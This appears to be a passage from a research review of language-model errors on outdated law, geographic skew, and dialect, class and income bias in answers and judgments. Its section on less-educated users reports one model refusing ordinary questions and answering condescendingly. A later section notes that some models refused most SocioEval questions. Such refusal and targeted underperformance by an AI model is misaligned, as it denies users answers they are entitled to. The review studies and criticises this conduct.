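Newer models do better on the old law. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.410 at its best setting and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.323, though both scored around 0.7 on new-law cases at those settings. The scores may also overstate the practical harm, because the Code kept much of the old statutes' content, so a model can cite the wrong version and still be right about who should win.

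### Norwegian amounts that were never in force

Both studies asked models to apply rules. Nicolaysen (2026), in *norregel*, asked for numbers under Norwegian law on a given date, such as a tax rate, an age limit or an amount in kroner. Every question comes with the history of the correct value, so the scoring program can recognise an answer that used to be correct.

On the 880 main questions, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the correct value 46.7% of the time, an outdated one 6.5% of the time and some other wrong value 46.4% of the time, all from memory. In numbers of answers, 57 were outdated, 49 were values that came into force only later, and 359 matched nothing in the recorded history. For this model, then, staleness and recency bias together caused far fewer errors than values that seem never to have applied. (The 359 are an upper limit, because some of the histories start late and an older value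 would not appear in them.)

The type of question probably explains much of the contrast with the Chinese results. A model that must choose between an old statute and a new one has essentially two possible answers, whereas an amount in kroner could be almost anything. Opus 5.5 was right on 71% of percentages but only 33% of amounts. Its overall score may even overstate its knowledge, because in 234 of the 880 questions some earlier value equalled the right one, so an outdated answer would have counted as correct.

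Nicolaysen also tested directly for staleness by checking whether outdated answers were more common for values that took effect after a model's stated cutoff. Only one usable question had such a value for Opus 5.5, so Nicolaysen pooled five other models from Anthropic and Google in a second run. Among answers with a readable number, outdated ones were 17.8 percentage points more common for values that took effect after the cutoff than for those that took effect before it (95% confidence interval 7.7 to 28.9).

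But a wrong guess is more likely to match an old value by chance when there are more old values. Values that took effect after the cutoff had on average about eight to ten different predecessors, depending on the model, while those from before it had about six. A model guessing among 50 equally likely figures would match one of nine old values 18% of the time and one of six 12% of the time, even if it remembered none of them.

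Nicolaysen had planned a fairer count in advance. An answer counts as outdated only if it matches the most recent value that differs from the correct one, so each question has only one outdated answer. With this count, the difference fell to 3.9 points, with an interval from −3.6 to 12.7. Because the interval includes zero, Nicolaysen does not consider the evidence for staleness robust.

The fairer count also has a weakness, because it can miss outdated answers. If a rate changes every year and a model's effective cutoff is two years before its stated one, the model may give a value that is two or three versions old, which the count ignores. The test has only 115 readable answers about values from after the cutoffs, too few to distinguish such outdated answers from lucky guesses.

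### Voting rules in the 2026 midterms

In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR on a study of seven chatbots conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9% of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. The study counted the two together, so it is unclear how many errors came from old rules. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

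About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

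Nix (2026) reports in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* that an earlier study found nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. This does not show that the answers had improved by October, because an incomplete answer may contain no errors.

These chatbots drew on web pages as well as their training data. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), the nonprofit's own summary, counts 1,571,181 citations across 151,872 answers, or about ten per answer. Many of the errors must have occurred when the chatbots had web pages available.

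### Does web search remove the problem?

The case for web search is that law is public, so a model that can look it up has no need to remember it. Search certainly helps. In the German test it raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's correct outcomes on recent changes from 24% to 63%. To remove the problem, however, the system must first decide to search, and then four more premises have to hold:

1. The version that applies is online, and the search finds it.
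2. The pages that the search returns are accurate, or the model notices when they are not.
3. The model works out which version governs the case.
4. The model reasons correctly from the text.

Current law is usually easy to find online, but past versions are harder to find. Germany has no official, public, machine-readable database of past statutes, so Prior and colleagues used a privately run website. General web search also seems to favour current law. Prior and colleagues split the questions about older law at October 2014. With web search, models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher (out of 1) on the later questions than on the earlier ones, and no other setting showed a statistically significant difference. Search can therefore reduce outdated answers while making recency bias worse. ChatGPT-5.2 got slightly fewer outcomes right on older law with search than without it.

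In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots produced for addresses across the United States. The chatbots often made mistakes because they cited websites with wrong information, and AI appeared to have helped write those websites.

Models don't reliably notice that a page is out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked models time-sensitive yes-or-no questions from a 2019 test set, with and without the set's accompanying passages. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the old answer key. With the passages, it agreed with current facts 12.2 points less often. The outdated text led it away from answers it could otherwise get right. The models tested were small ones from 2023 and 2024, and larger ones may be better at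 resisting outdated text.

An incomplete record of which documents are still in force can cause similar trouble. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked models to check answers that cited internet technical standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 23 of 24 replacements from the dates and summaries of both documents, but only one when the researchers added a record that wrongly listed the old document as in force. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9. When warned that the record might be incomplete, both models recognised most of the replacements they had missed because of it, but false alarms also returned.

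Legal databases don't always reflect court rulings. An online copy of Kenya's Employment Act, for example, still includes the thirteen-month rule that the courts struck down. A date filter that tracks only amendments by parliament would treat the rule as current law.

Even a complete database does not settle which version of a law governs a case. The date filter in the German test worked well partly because every question stated the relevant date and a simple program could extract it. The Chinese guarantee dispute has at least two dates, that of the guarantee and that of the judgment, and a contract can start under the old law and continue under the new one. Huang and colleagues conclude that filtering by date cannot resolve such cases by itself, because someone must first decide which event counts and whether an exception applies. Their results with hints suggest that instructing the model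 to check both points is a useful addition to retrieval, at least for some models.

The last premise, that the model reasons correctly, failed about half the time under nearly ideal conditions. Both models had a date-filtered database that came from the same website as the test questions and covered the same six statutes, but their reasoning was fully correct in only 46 to 51% of answers about recent changes. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to combine several provisions of older law, it reached the right outcome in 74 to 79% of cases, but its reasoning was fully correct in only 29 to 37%.

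Faulty reasoning can matter even when the conclusion is right. If the tenant argues that an email is a kind of written letter, the landlord can correctly answer that it is not, so the tenant needs to cite the 2025 wording.

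## Regional skew: what models know, assume and prefer about places

Llama 3.1 70B applied American standards to factory workers with lead in their blood. It may have learned little about European rules, or it may have learned them but defaulted to treating the factory as American. Researchers often call both problems "geographic bias", and use the same term for a tendency to rate some places as better than others.

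### Knowledge, default or ranking

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked models in Spanish for the national emergency phone number, without naming a country. One answer was 911, which works in Mexico and the United States, but Spain's number is 112. They also reran their questions with the place named, as in "Locale: Mexico". Comparing the two versions separates what a model assumes from what it knows. Testing how a model ranks places requires questions with no factual answer.

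| Question | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Place left open | "What is the emergency number?", in Spanish | A default, if the answer is wrong for Spain but naming Spain corrects it |
| Place named | The same question with "Locale: Spain" | A knowledge gap, if the answer is still wrong |
| Two places, no factual answer | "Which country has smarter people, A or B?" | A ranking, if the same kinds of place keep winning |

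The test isn't perfect, because a strong default can override a named place and look like missing knowledge. The pattern of wrong answers helps distinguish the two. A model that hasn't learned Spain's emergency number should make varied mistakes, while one with a strong American default will keep giving 911.

### What models know about places

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population and unemployment, in about 200 countries. They scored each answer with this formula:

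error = |a − b| ÷ max(a, b)

Here a is the model's figure and b is the World Bank's. If a model answers 50 million for a country of 40 million people, the error is 0.2. The average error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa. It was 0.346 for high-income countries and 0.480 for low-income ones.

The World Bank publishes the same statistics for nearly every country, and Moayeri and colleagues think many of the models were trained on them. If so, the gap probably comes from how often other documents repeat each figure, which fits the earlier evidence on document counts.

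But some of the gap may come from the statistics. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model that always answered 100% would do very well on rich countries without knowing anything about them. Carbon emissions per person are very low in many poor countries, so even an answer of 0.2 tonnes where the truth is 0.1 has an error of 0.5. Emissions were one of the three statistics that seemed to drive the regional differences.

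Stillman and Kruspe (2025), in *Biased Geolocation in LLMs*, used a task that avoids this problem. They picked 20 random points on land in each of 177 countries, gave the coordinates to four small or medium-sized open models, and asked for the country. The best model, Llama 3 8B, named the correct country for an average of 13.3 of the 20 points in European countries, 10.1 in North American, 7.9 in Asian and 3.3 in African ones. All four models did worse in Africa than on any other inhabited continent. Llama 3 8B named the right continent for an average of 15.7 of the 20 points in each African country, so it usually placed them in Africa but chose the wrong country, often South Africa or Mozambique.

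Decoupes and colleagues, whose count of city names in model vocabularies came up earlier, also tested whether models represent distances between cities accurately. The *semantic distance* between two cities is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the lists of numbers that represent them in the model, so it is zero when the lists point in the same direction. For the three largest cities in each country, the researchers averaged the distances to all the other cities and calculated

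distortion = (1 + semantic distance) ÷ (1 + geographic distance)

with geographic distance scaled to run from 0 to 1. The division corrects for real remoteness, since Sydney is far from most cities. Suppose two countries both have a semantic distance of 0.5, but their geographic distances are 0.6 and 0.2 (invented numbers). Their distortions are 0.94 and 1.25, so the second country is more isolated in the model than its location explains.

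A high score doesn't mean the model has false beliefs about a country. The researchers averaged the lists for the fragments of a city's name when the city was missing from the vocabulary, and those fragments may have little to do with the place. They still found that the regions most vulnerable to natural disasters were often among those the models covered poorly, which matters if aid agencies use models to sort messages during a crisis.

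These models are old, but the regional gap has persisted. *TiEBe* (2025), a test with more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions, found that models recalled more about countries with higher incomes and more schooling. In *ListQA* (2026), where models answer with lists of facts, every family and size of model did worst on Africa and Asia. South America was among the best-scoring continents, so the gap does not simply follow wealth. North American material makes up 78% of that test, so its overall score is a poor measure of how models do on the weak regions.

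Models also have large gaps in their knowledge of the United States, the country they cover best. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) has 14,782 questions about 526 American counties, based on census data, local news and local Reddit forums. None of the 13 models tested got more than 56.8% of the non-numerical questions right. For numerical questions, such as a county's median household income, an answer had to be within 2% of the true figure, and the best score was 15.5%.

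Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the non-numerical questions from 52.5% to 56.8% but lowered GPT-4.1's from 47.0% to 35.6%. In *WorldBench*, by contrast, retrieval cut a Cohere model's error from 0.416 to 0.231 and its gap between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02. The sources may partly explain the difference. National statistics are in a few well-organised databases, while facts about a county are scattered across newsletters and forum threads that search engines index poorly.

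More text about a place does not always help models answer questions about it. *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested models on more than 12,000 questions from the same three kinds of source. Models did better for cities than for rural areas on questions from local news, but worse for cities on questions from social media, where city conversations were more complex and had more slang.

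### What models assume when no place is named

*Location Not Found* has 44 questions about topics such as the legal drinking age and the end of the tax year. The researchers had the questions translated into 12 languages and collected the correct answers for 49 countries and regions. They then asked 32 models the questions, with no instructions and no hint of a place except the language.

The study measured bias toward the United States by taking the share of responses that included the American answer and subtracting the share expected by coincidence. (The drinking age is 21 in Indonesia too, so a model that answers "21" to an Indonesian question isn't necessarily defaulting to the American answer.) Across the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses, compared with an expected 26%. The difference ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage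 points for Grok 4.

Many of these responses still contained a valid answer. In 17.5% of all responses, the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one, for example by listing the dialling codes of South Korea, the United States and Japan in reply to a question in Korean. In 8.7%, several answers were valid and the model chose the one that matched the American answer, such as 911 in reply to a question in Spanish. The clearest failures were the 6.5% in which the American answer replaced the local one. For example, a model that was asked in French when "the constitution" was signed gave the date of the American one, 17 September 1787.

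Among countries that share a language, the models' answers were skewed towards the more populous ones. In English they over-represented the United States and under-represented South Africa, Australia and New Zealand. In French they over-represented France at the expense of Haiti, Congo and Mali. Mor-Lan and colleagues divided each country's share of the models' answers by its share of the correct answers in the test, so a score of 1 is neutral. The score rose by about 0.19 for each tenfold increase in population.

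There is a case for such a default. If a model must guess where a Spanish speaker lives, Mexico will be right for more people than Honduras. But the errors then always affect people in the smaller countries. A model can avoid most of the harm by stating its assumption ("in Mexico, call 911") or asking where the user is.

Naming the place in the question did not remove all the American answers. Among models that got more than 70% of these questions right, the more accurate ones tended to have a larger share of American answers among their errors (a correlation of 0.64). Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that greater capability removes random mistakes but leaves the American default in place. That may overstate the problem, because the share of American answers can rise while their number falls. If one model makes 40 errors, 8 of them American, and a better one makes 10, 4 of them American, the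 share doubles from 20% to 40% but the number halves.

A default can also make advice useless without making it false. Suppose a nurse at a rural clinic with no scanner asks how to confirm a suspected stroke. "Order a CT scan" is sound advice that the nurse can't follow. A recommendation for a drug that no local pharmacy stocks is similarly useless, as is a planting date taken from another climate. *Location Not Found* would not detect this problem because it tests facts such as phone numbers and tax dates. An ordinary medical exam, even one written in Africa, would also miss it unless the questions specified what the clinic had or the answers differed from those in American textbooks.

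### When the model knows where the user is

Developers often try to prevent such mistakes by adding the user's location to the model's input. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (Col and Chan, 2026) tested whether this also changes answers to requests unrelated to location. Col and Chan gave five models 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor involving time", and repeated each one for users in 193 countries. The location appeared in a short user profile above the request, in the *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions to the model), or in both. They then counted the responses that mentioned the user's country or a place in it.

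Without a location, at most 0.04% of responses did so. With one, the rates were much higher.

| Model | Location in system prompt | Location in both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.2% | 10.3% |

For a user in Kiribati, Qwen3-8B wrote "Time is a tide in Kiribati". Countries in Oceania were mentioned most often, and those in Asia were generally mentioned less often than average.

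The system prompt's instruction to "avoid being generic" may also have led the models to add local detail, but it can't fully explain the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the user's country in 16.0% of responses even when the location appeared only in the profile, which had no such instruction.

When Col and Chan replaced the country in the profile with the word "Unknown", Llama 3.1 8B treated "Unknown" as a place in up to 2.9% of responses, with phrases such as "in the kingdom of Unknown". The exact rate is uncertain because the count relied mainly on word matching, and "unknown" is also an ordinary adjective.

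A mention of Kiribati in a metaphor does little harm, and some users may like it. The result matters more because it suggests that models use a location whether or not it is relevant. Matching place names cannot detect subtler changes, such as a story that relies on national stereotypes or a simpler explanation for users in some countries, so the experiment does not show how much a location changes the substance of an answer.

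### Which places models rank higher

For *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to compare places 20.3 million times between March and May 2025. A typical question was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" They wrote 311 comparisons, on subjects from government to bread, and applied them to 197 countries and to selected states, cities and neighbourhoods. They also instructed the model to pick one place and reply with only its name.

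Preliminary tests showed that for some questions the model always chose whichever country was listed first. The researchers therefore asked about every pair in both orders, which took 197 × 196 = 38,612 queries for each question comparing countries. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model chose the other country both times. Its score stayed the same if the answers conflicted. Total scores could range from −196 to 196.

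In the ranking for "smarter" people, every high-income country was in the top group. Tunisia and South Africa were the only African countries above the middle, and Chad came last. The rankings didn't always follow wealth. Iran came first for poetry, and Brazil and Nigeria both scored highly for music.

Kerche and colleagues sort the causes into five types.

| Type of bias | Proposed cause | Example |
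|---|---|---|
| Availability | Developers can easily collect text about some places, especially in English, but not others | France first for bread, sub-Saharan Africa low |
| Pattern | The model repeats common word pairings, whatever the evidence | Chad last for "smarter" people |
| Averaging | Many different sources merge into one dominant association | Iran first for poetry |
| Trope | A familiar stereotype fills in for missing information | Costa Rica first for "vibes", North Korea last |
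| Proxy | Something countable replaces the quality in question | The United States and Israel high for "entrepreneurial spirit", perhaps because they have many start-ups |

The researchers measured the rankings, but the typology is their interpretation. They had no access to the training data and did not test the rankings against other statistics. They acknowledge that the types overlap, and they use Persian poetry as an example of averaging in one passage and of a trope in another. A low score for intelligence could come from word pairings, a lack of text or published test results, and the rankings alone don't show which.

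One objection is that hardly anyone forces a chatbot to choose like this. Someone who asks ChatGPT for the best country in the world gets a list of criteria and several candidates, and an instruction to pick one removes the caution that post-training added. Kerche and colleagues accept that forced choices suppress nuance, but reply that they expose associations that polite wording hides. They also argue that the developer interface they used is a public product, so such queries are part of how people use the system. When they asked ChatGPT the open question, it listed only high-income countries, most of them Western.

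Studies using other methods have found similar skews. Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, had models rate places on subjective qualities such as the attractiveness and intelligence of their residents, and richer places got better ratings. *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, by Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi, found differences between rich and poor countries in two ordinary uses of models, travel recommendations and stories set in particular places. Stories set in poorer countries more often conveyed hardship and sadness.

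The reply works for the direction of the preference but not for its size. Kerche and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of 0.1, low enough to exaggerate small preferences. At that setting, a model that prefers Germany by 55% to 45% would choose it about 88% of the time. A country near the bottom of a ranking may therefore have narrowly lost many of its comparisons. The model also sometimes preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C, so its choices don't seem to follow one consistent ranking.

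The model returned a tie or a refusal in about 16% of the comparisons between countries, most often when the question was insulting, such as which people were uglier or more stupid. It did so least often for questions about whole societies, such as safety or political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that human ratings in post-training taught the model to avoid insulting people but not to avoid judging countries.

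### Whose values the answers resemble

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries the same questions about subjects such as religion, authority and trust. Researchers use the answers to place each country on a map with two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression. If a model answers the same questions, its answers give it a position on the map too. Its distance from a country is

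distance = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

where x and y are the positions on the two scales. A model at (1, 2) is 5 units from a country at (−2, −2).

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, did this for five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. All five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then told the models to answer like a person from a particular country. For GPT-4 and the two later models, this brought the answers closer to that country's position for 71 to 81% of countries, but didn't help for the rest. By the test at the start of this section, much of the mismatch was therefore a default, because naming a country could move the models towards its values.

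A country's average position is a poor target for a model, though. Suppose half the people in a country answer 1 on a ten-point question about divorce and the other half answer 9. A model that always answers 5 would match the average exactly, even though nobody in the country gave that answer. Comparing the whole spread of answers would expose this, because to match it the model would have to answer 1 and 9 equally often.

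Even if a model reproduced the spread of views within a country, that would not show which view a particular user holds. Someone who wants help with a letter to a divorced sister needs advice that fits their own family, and their country is weak evidence of what that family believes.

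## Income, class and dialect

Users rarely tell a model what they earn, but their spelling, grammar and passing remarks can hint at it. Because of these hints, a model may give poorer users worse answers than richer users who ask the same thing. It may also judge poorer people more harshly when it assesses them, for example when screening job applicants.

The two harms, worse service and biased judgments, need separate tests. Researchers test service by asking questions with known answers, changing only how the user writes or describes themselves, and comparing accuracy. They test judgments by keeping the evidence about a person the same, changing only the clues to class, and comparing the decisions. A model can pass one test and fail the other. For example, it may answer questions written in a dialect accurately but assign speakers of that dialect worse jobs.

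Dialect is an imperfect stand-in for class. Much of the research concerns African American English, which many well-off people speak, so the results mix class with race.

### The same problem in two dialects

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) used parallel texts, which express the same meaning in standard American English and African American English. Some were tweets that people had rewritten in standard English, and others were 1,200 problems in programming, logic, arithmetic and planning.

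The tweets in African American English took an average of about 70 more tokens per 1,000 words than standard English, which makes them more expensive to process where developers charge by the token. Appalachian and Chicano English also took more tokens, while Indian and Singaporean English took fewer. Yang points out that this order roughly matches the groups' incomes in the United States. The match may be a coincidence, since the comparison covers only six dialects. A dialect that leaves out small words will also take fewer tokens regardless of its speakers' incomes.

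Accuracy on the problems was lower in African American English for every model tested. These are the percentages of correct answers with step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Standard American English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 |

GPT-5.5's share of wrong answers rose from 8.9% to 12.0%, an increase of about a third. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) cites work that found similar gaps for other varieties, including Indian and Singaporean English. Those two take fewer tokens than standard English in Yang's count, so extra tokens cannot fully explain the gaps.

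The way the tokenizer splits words could still do harm. It may keep "building" whole but split "buildin'" into three pieces that rarely appear together in the training data. To test this, Yang gave nine smaller models the problems in both dialects, split into single characters. If the usual splits caused the accuracy gap, this should have narrowed it, but the gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. However, these models were trained on text split in the usual way, so the tokenizer may still have had an effect during training.

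Yang then tested whether the models would learn differently from the two dialects. For each document, the training program calculates a *gradient*, a list of numbers giving the direction in which to adjust each parameter. If a model treated dialect as only a difference in wording, two versions of the same problem should produce similar gradients. The cosine similarity of the gradients averaged 0.35 for the same problem in two dialects, but 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English.

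Yang concludes that dialect text is harder for models to learn from. The figures support a narrower claim, because a gradient reflects the prediction of every word and so depends on spelling and grammar as well as the problem. Randomly deleting 15% of the characters from a standard text lowered the similarity to 0.36, about as much as changing the dialect did. What a model learns from one dialect may carry over poorly to the other, but Yang did not train any models to check.

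Unusual spelling alone does not explain the lower accuracy. Random character errors and translation into other languages lowered the models' accuracy by 0.04 to 1.23 percentage points, whereas African American English lowered it by 3.09. A shortage of training text in the dialect could contribute, since quality filters tend to favour writing from wealthier areas. The models' perplexity on the problems was roughly 1.7 times as high in African American English, which is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it.

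In post-training, developers often use a *reward model*, which learns from human ratings to score another model's answers. Yang gave ten reward models the same problems and correct answers in standard English and African American English. On average, they scored standard English higher for programming and African American English higher for logic and planning, with no significant difference for arithmetic. All the differences were small. Post-training on such inconsistent scores is unlikely to correct a gap that runs in one direction.

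Yang also had the reward models score single words and fragments as answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Answers found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher than answers found only in standard texts, such as "Calculate". But "Calculate" is an odd answer to that question in any dialect, so this is weak evidence of a preference for dialect.

### When the user seems less educated

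In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. Multiple choice suits this test because the correct option is the same for everyone, whereas a simpler explanation can be appropriate for someone with little schooling.

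In one experiment, the biographies for each country had the same hobbies and very similar wording but different levels of education. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
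| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell sharply only for the user who was both Iranian and less educated, while GPT-4's hardly changed. Llama 3 did worse with every biography, even that of the educated American, so any personal detail may have lowered its accuracy. Its score for the less educated Iranian was 23 points lower than with no biography, but only 11 points lower than for the educated Iranian.

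Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, against 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography. It correctly answered a question about nuclear bombs when given no biography, but when the biography described a Russian villager, it declined and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. Examining the refusals, the researchers found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users.

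Some of Claude's answers read as if the villager in the biography had written them. One answer about investing included the line "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." The model may have been role-playing the villager instead of answering them. That would be a different fault from looking down on users, though the user gets a poor answer either way.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. But assistants that remember details from earlier conversations may have similar information about their users. Condescension also occurred without biographies. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* describes a 2024 study by Fleisig and colleagues, in which native speakers of ten varieties of English assessed replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The replies often used demeaning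 or stereotyped language when the user wrote in a variety other than standard American or British English.

### Judging people by their dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method in which listeners rate speakers of different dialects. Without mentioning race, they gave 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American or standard English and asked for predictions about the writers. One pair of texts differed only in a few dialect features, such as "I be so happy" instead of "I am so happy".

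The models associated African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook and guard, and standard English with jobs such as professor and economist. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendant had committed murder and the models had to choose between life in prison and death, they chose death for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

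These percentages show that dialect can sway a decision. They do not predict the outcome of a real trial, because a court would not decide a case on a tweet alone and other evidence might outweigh dialect. Some of the texts differed in content as well as dialect, but the results were similar when the meaning was the same.

Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive traits, such as "brilliant", when asked directly about African Americans, but inferred only negative traits, such as "lazy", when African American English was the only cue. Larger models processed the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

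Later studies found dialect prejudice in newer models. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated tweets in African American English more negatively, and the gap grew when both versions of a tweet appeared together. This matters for hiring, where a model may have to rank applicants. However, the effect was not consistent in other versions of Llama.

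Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on seven dialects such as Bavarian and Low German. They paired 350 Wikipedia passages in dialect with standard German versions and asked the models to make decisions about the two writers, such as which one should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. They scored the decisions like this:

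bias = share of decisions that fit the stereotype − share that go against it

A model that made 75 stereotyped choices out of 100 would score 0.5. All ten models showed bias on every trait tested, and Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave dialect writers the jobs that required less education. As in the country comparisons, the models had to make a choice that they might otherwise have avoided.

Both later studies found that naming the dialect made the bias worse, whereas Hofmann and colleagues found that models responded more favourably when a racial group was named. This may be because post-training taught models to avoid insulting racial groups but didn't teach them the same caution about dialects.

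### Choosing between social classes

In *SocioEval*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with questions that explicitly mention social class. They wrote 40 question templates, each asking a model to choose between two people without enough information to decide. One asks who should get a job with important clients, judging by first impressions of clothing. They filled each template with six pairs of classes, such as upper and working class, to make 240 questions. Two researchers read each answer and counted it as biased if it favoured a class, repeated a stereotype or treated class as a sign of ability.

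Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one biased answer out of 240 (0.42%). GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 gave biased answers between 5% and 7% of the time, and Mistral Small did so 33.75% of the time. Questions about lifestyle, such as clothing and diet, drew biased answers 25.13% of the time, compared with 2.31% for education and 0.26% for crime.

A low score does not necessarily mean that a model would rank people fairly. Anthropic's models refused more than 80% of the questions, and refusals counted as unbiased, but a model used to shortlist applicants has to choose someone. (In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' test, where the questions had correct answers, refusing counted as a failure.) The rates also do not show whether the models favoured richer or poorer people.

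The bias rate was 18.92% for upper against upper-middle class but only 10.58% for upper against working class, which does not fit Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that bias is greatest between distant classes. Models may classify a choice between rich and poor as discriminatory but one between two well-off people as harmless. Less direct clues to class, such as a person's occupation or neighbourhood, could also produce biased answers without triggering a refusal.

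### Income, housing and medical advice

In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether a patient's background changes medical recommendations. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 500 emergency cases and made 24 versions of each, one without a label and 23 with a label such as "low-income" or "unhoused". Nine other models answered four questions about each version, on urgency, further tests, admission and mental health assessment, for a total of 432,000 answers.

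The question about tests had four levels, from none to advanced imaging such as a CT scan. Qwen2 72B's average recommendation was 0.22 levels higher for high-income patients than for unlabelled ones, equivalent to moving 22 patients in every 100 up one level. The difference was 0.09 for the smaller Qwen2 7B. Combined, the nine models recommended significantly more testing for high-income patients than for unlabelled patients, and significantly less for low-income patients.

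Housing had a much larger effect on mental health referrals. GPT-4o's score for recommending a referral rose by 0.84 for unhoused patients, where a rise of 1 would mean every answer changed from no to yes. Several models also recommended hospital admission more often for unhoused patients, so the models did not simply recommend less care for poorer people.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Comparing 23 groups with unlabelled patients on four questions in nine models makes 828 comparisons, and about 41 would pass the usual 5% threshold even if labels had no effect. The version published in 2025 was larger, with 1,000 cases and 32 backgrounds, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the main patterns in that version, including more imaging for high-income patients,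 held after a correction for multiple comparisons.

The problem also occurs outside Western models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that income and insurance status often affected their output, and education less often. One of the models, Qwen, suggested transfers more often for uninsured patients.

### Prejudice or a sensible response?

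Advice can vary with income without being prejudiced. A good doctor may suggest a cheaper test first to a patient who cannot afford a scan. A patient with pneumonia who sleeps outdoors may need a hospital bed when someone with a warm home does not.

This defence does not fit Omar and colleagues' results on testing very well. The lowest option was "no need" for further tests, and a patient's income does not change whether a test is medically necessary. If poverty makes an illness more likely, that is a reason for more testing. Still, the study varied income without specifying who would pay, so the models may have treated low-income patients as uninsured.

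The mental health referrals are harder to defend. Two physicians reviewed cases in which at least five models had changed their answer from no to yes because of a label, and found no clinical reason for an assessment. One patient had vomiting and diarrhoea, and the labels that changed the answer included "unhoused" and "unemployed". Omar and colleagues accept that depression is more common among unhoused people, but consider the increase in referrals larger than this would justify.

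To tell prejudice from a sensible response, a study would have to vary income and price separately while keeping the medical facts the same. It would also need separate questions about what the patient needs and what the patient should do.

| Question to the model | The scan is free | The patient pays the full price |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests does this patient need? | Same answer at every income | Same answer at every income |
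| What should this patient do? | Same advice at every income | A cheaper plan may be sensible for a poorer patient |

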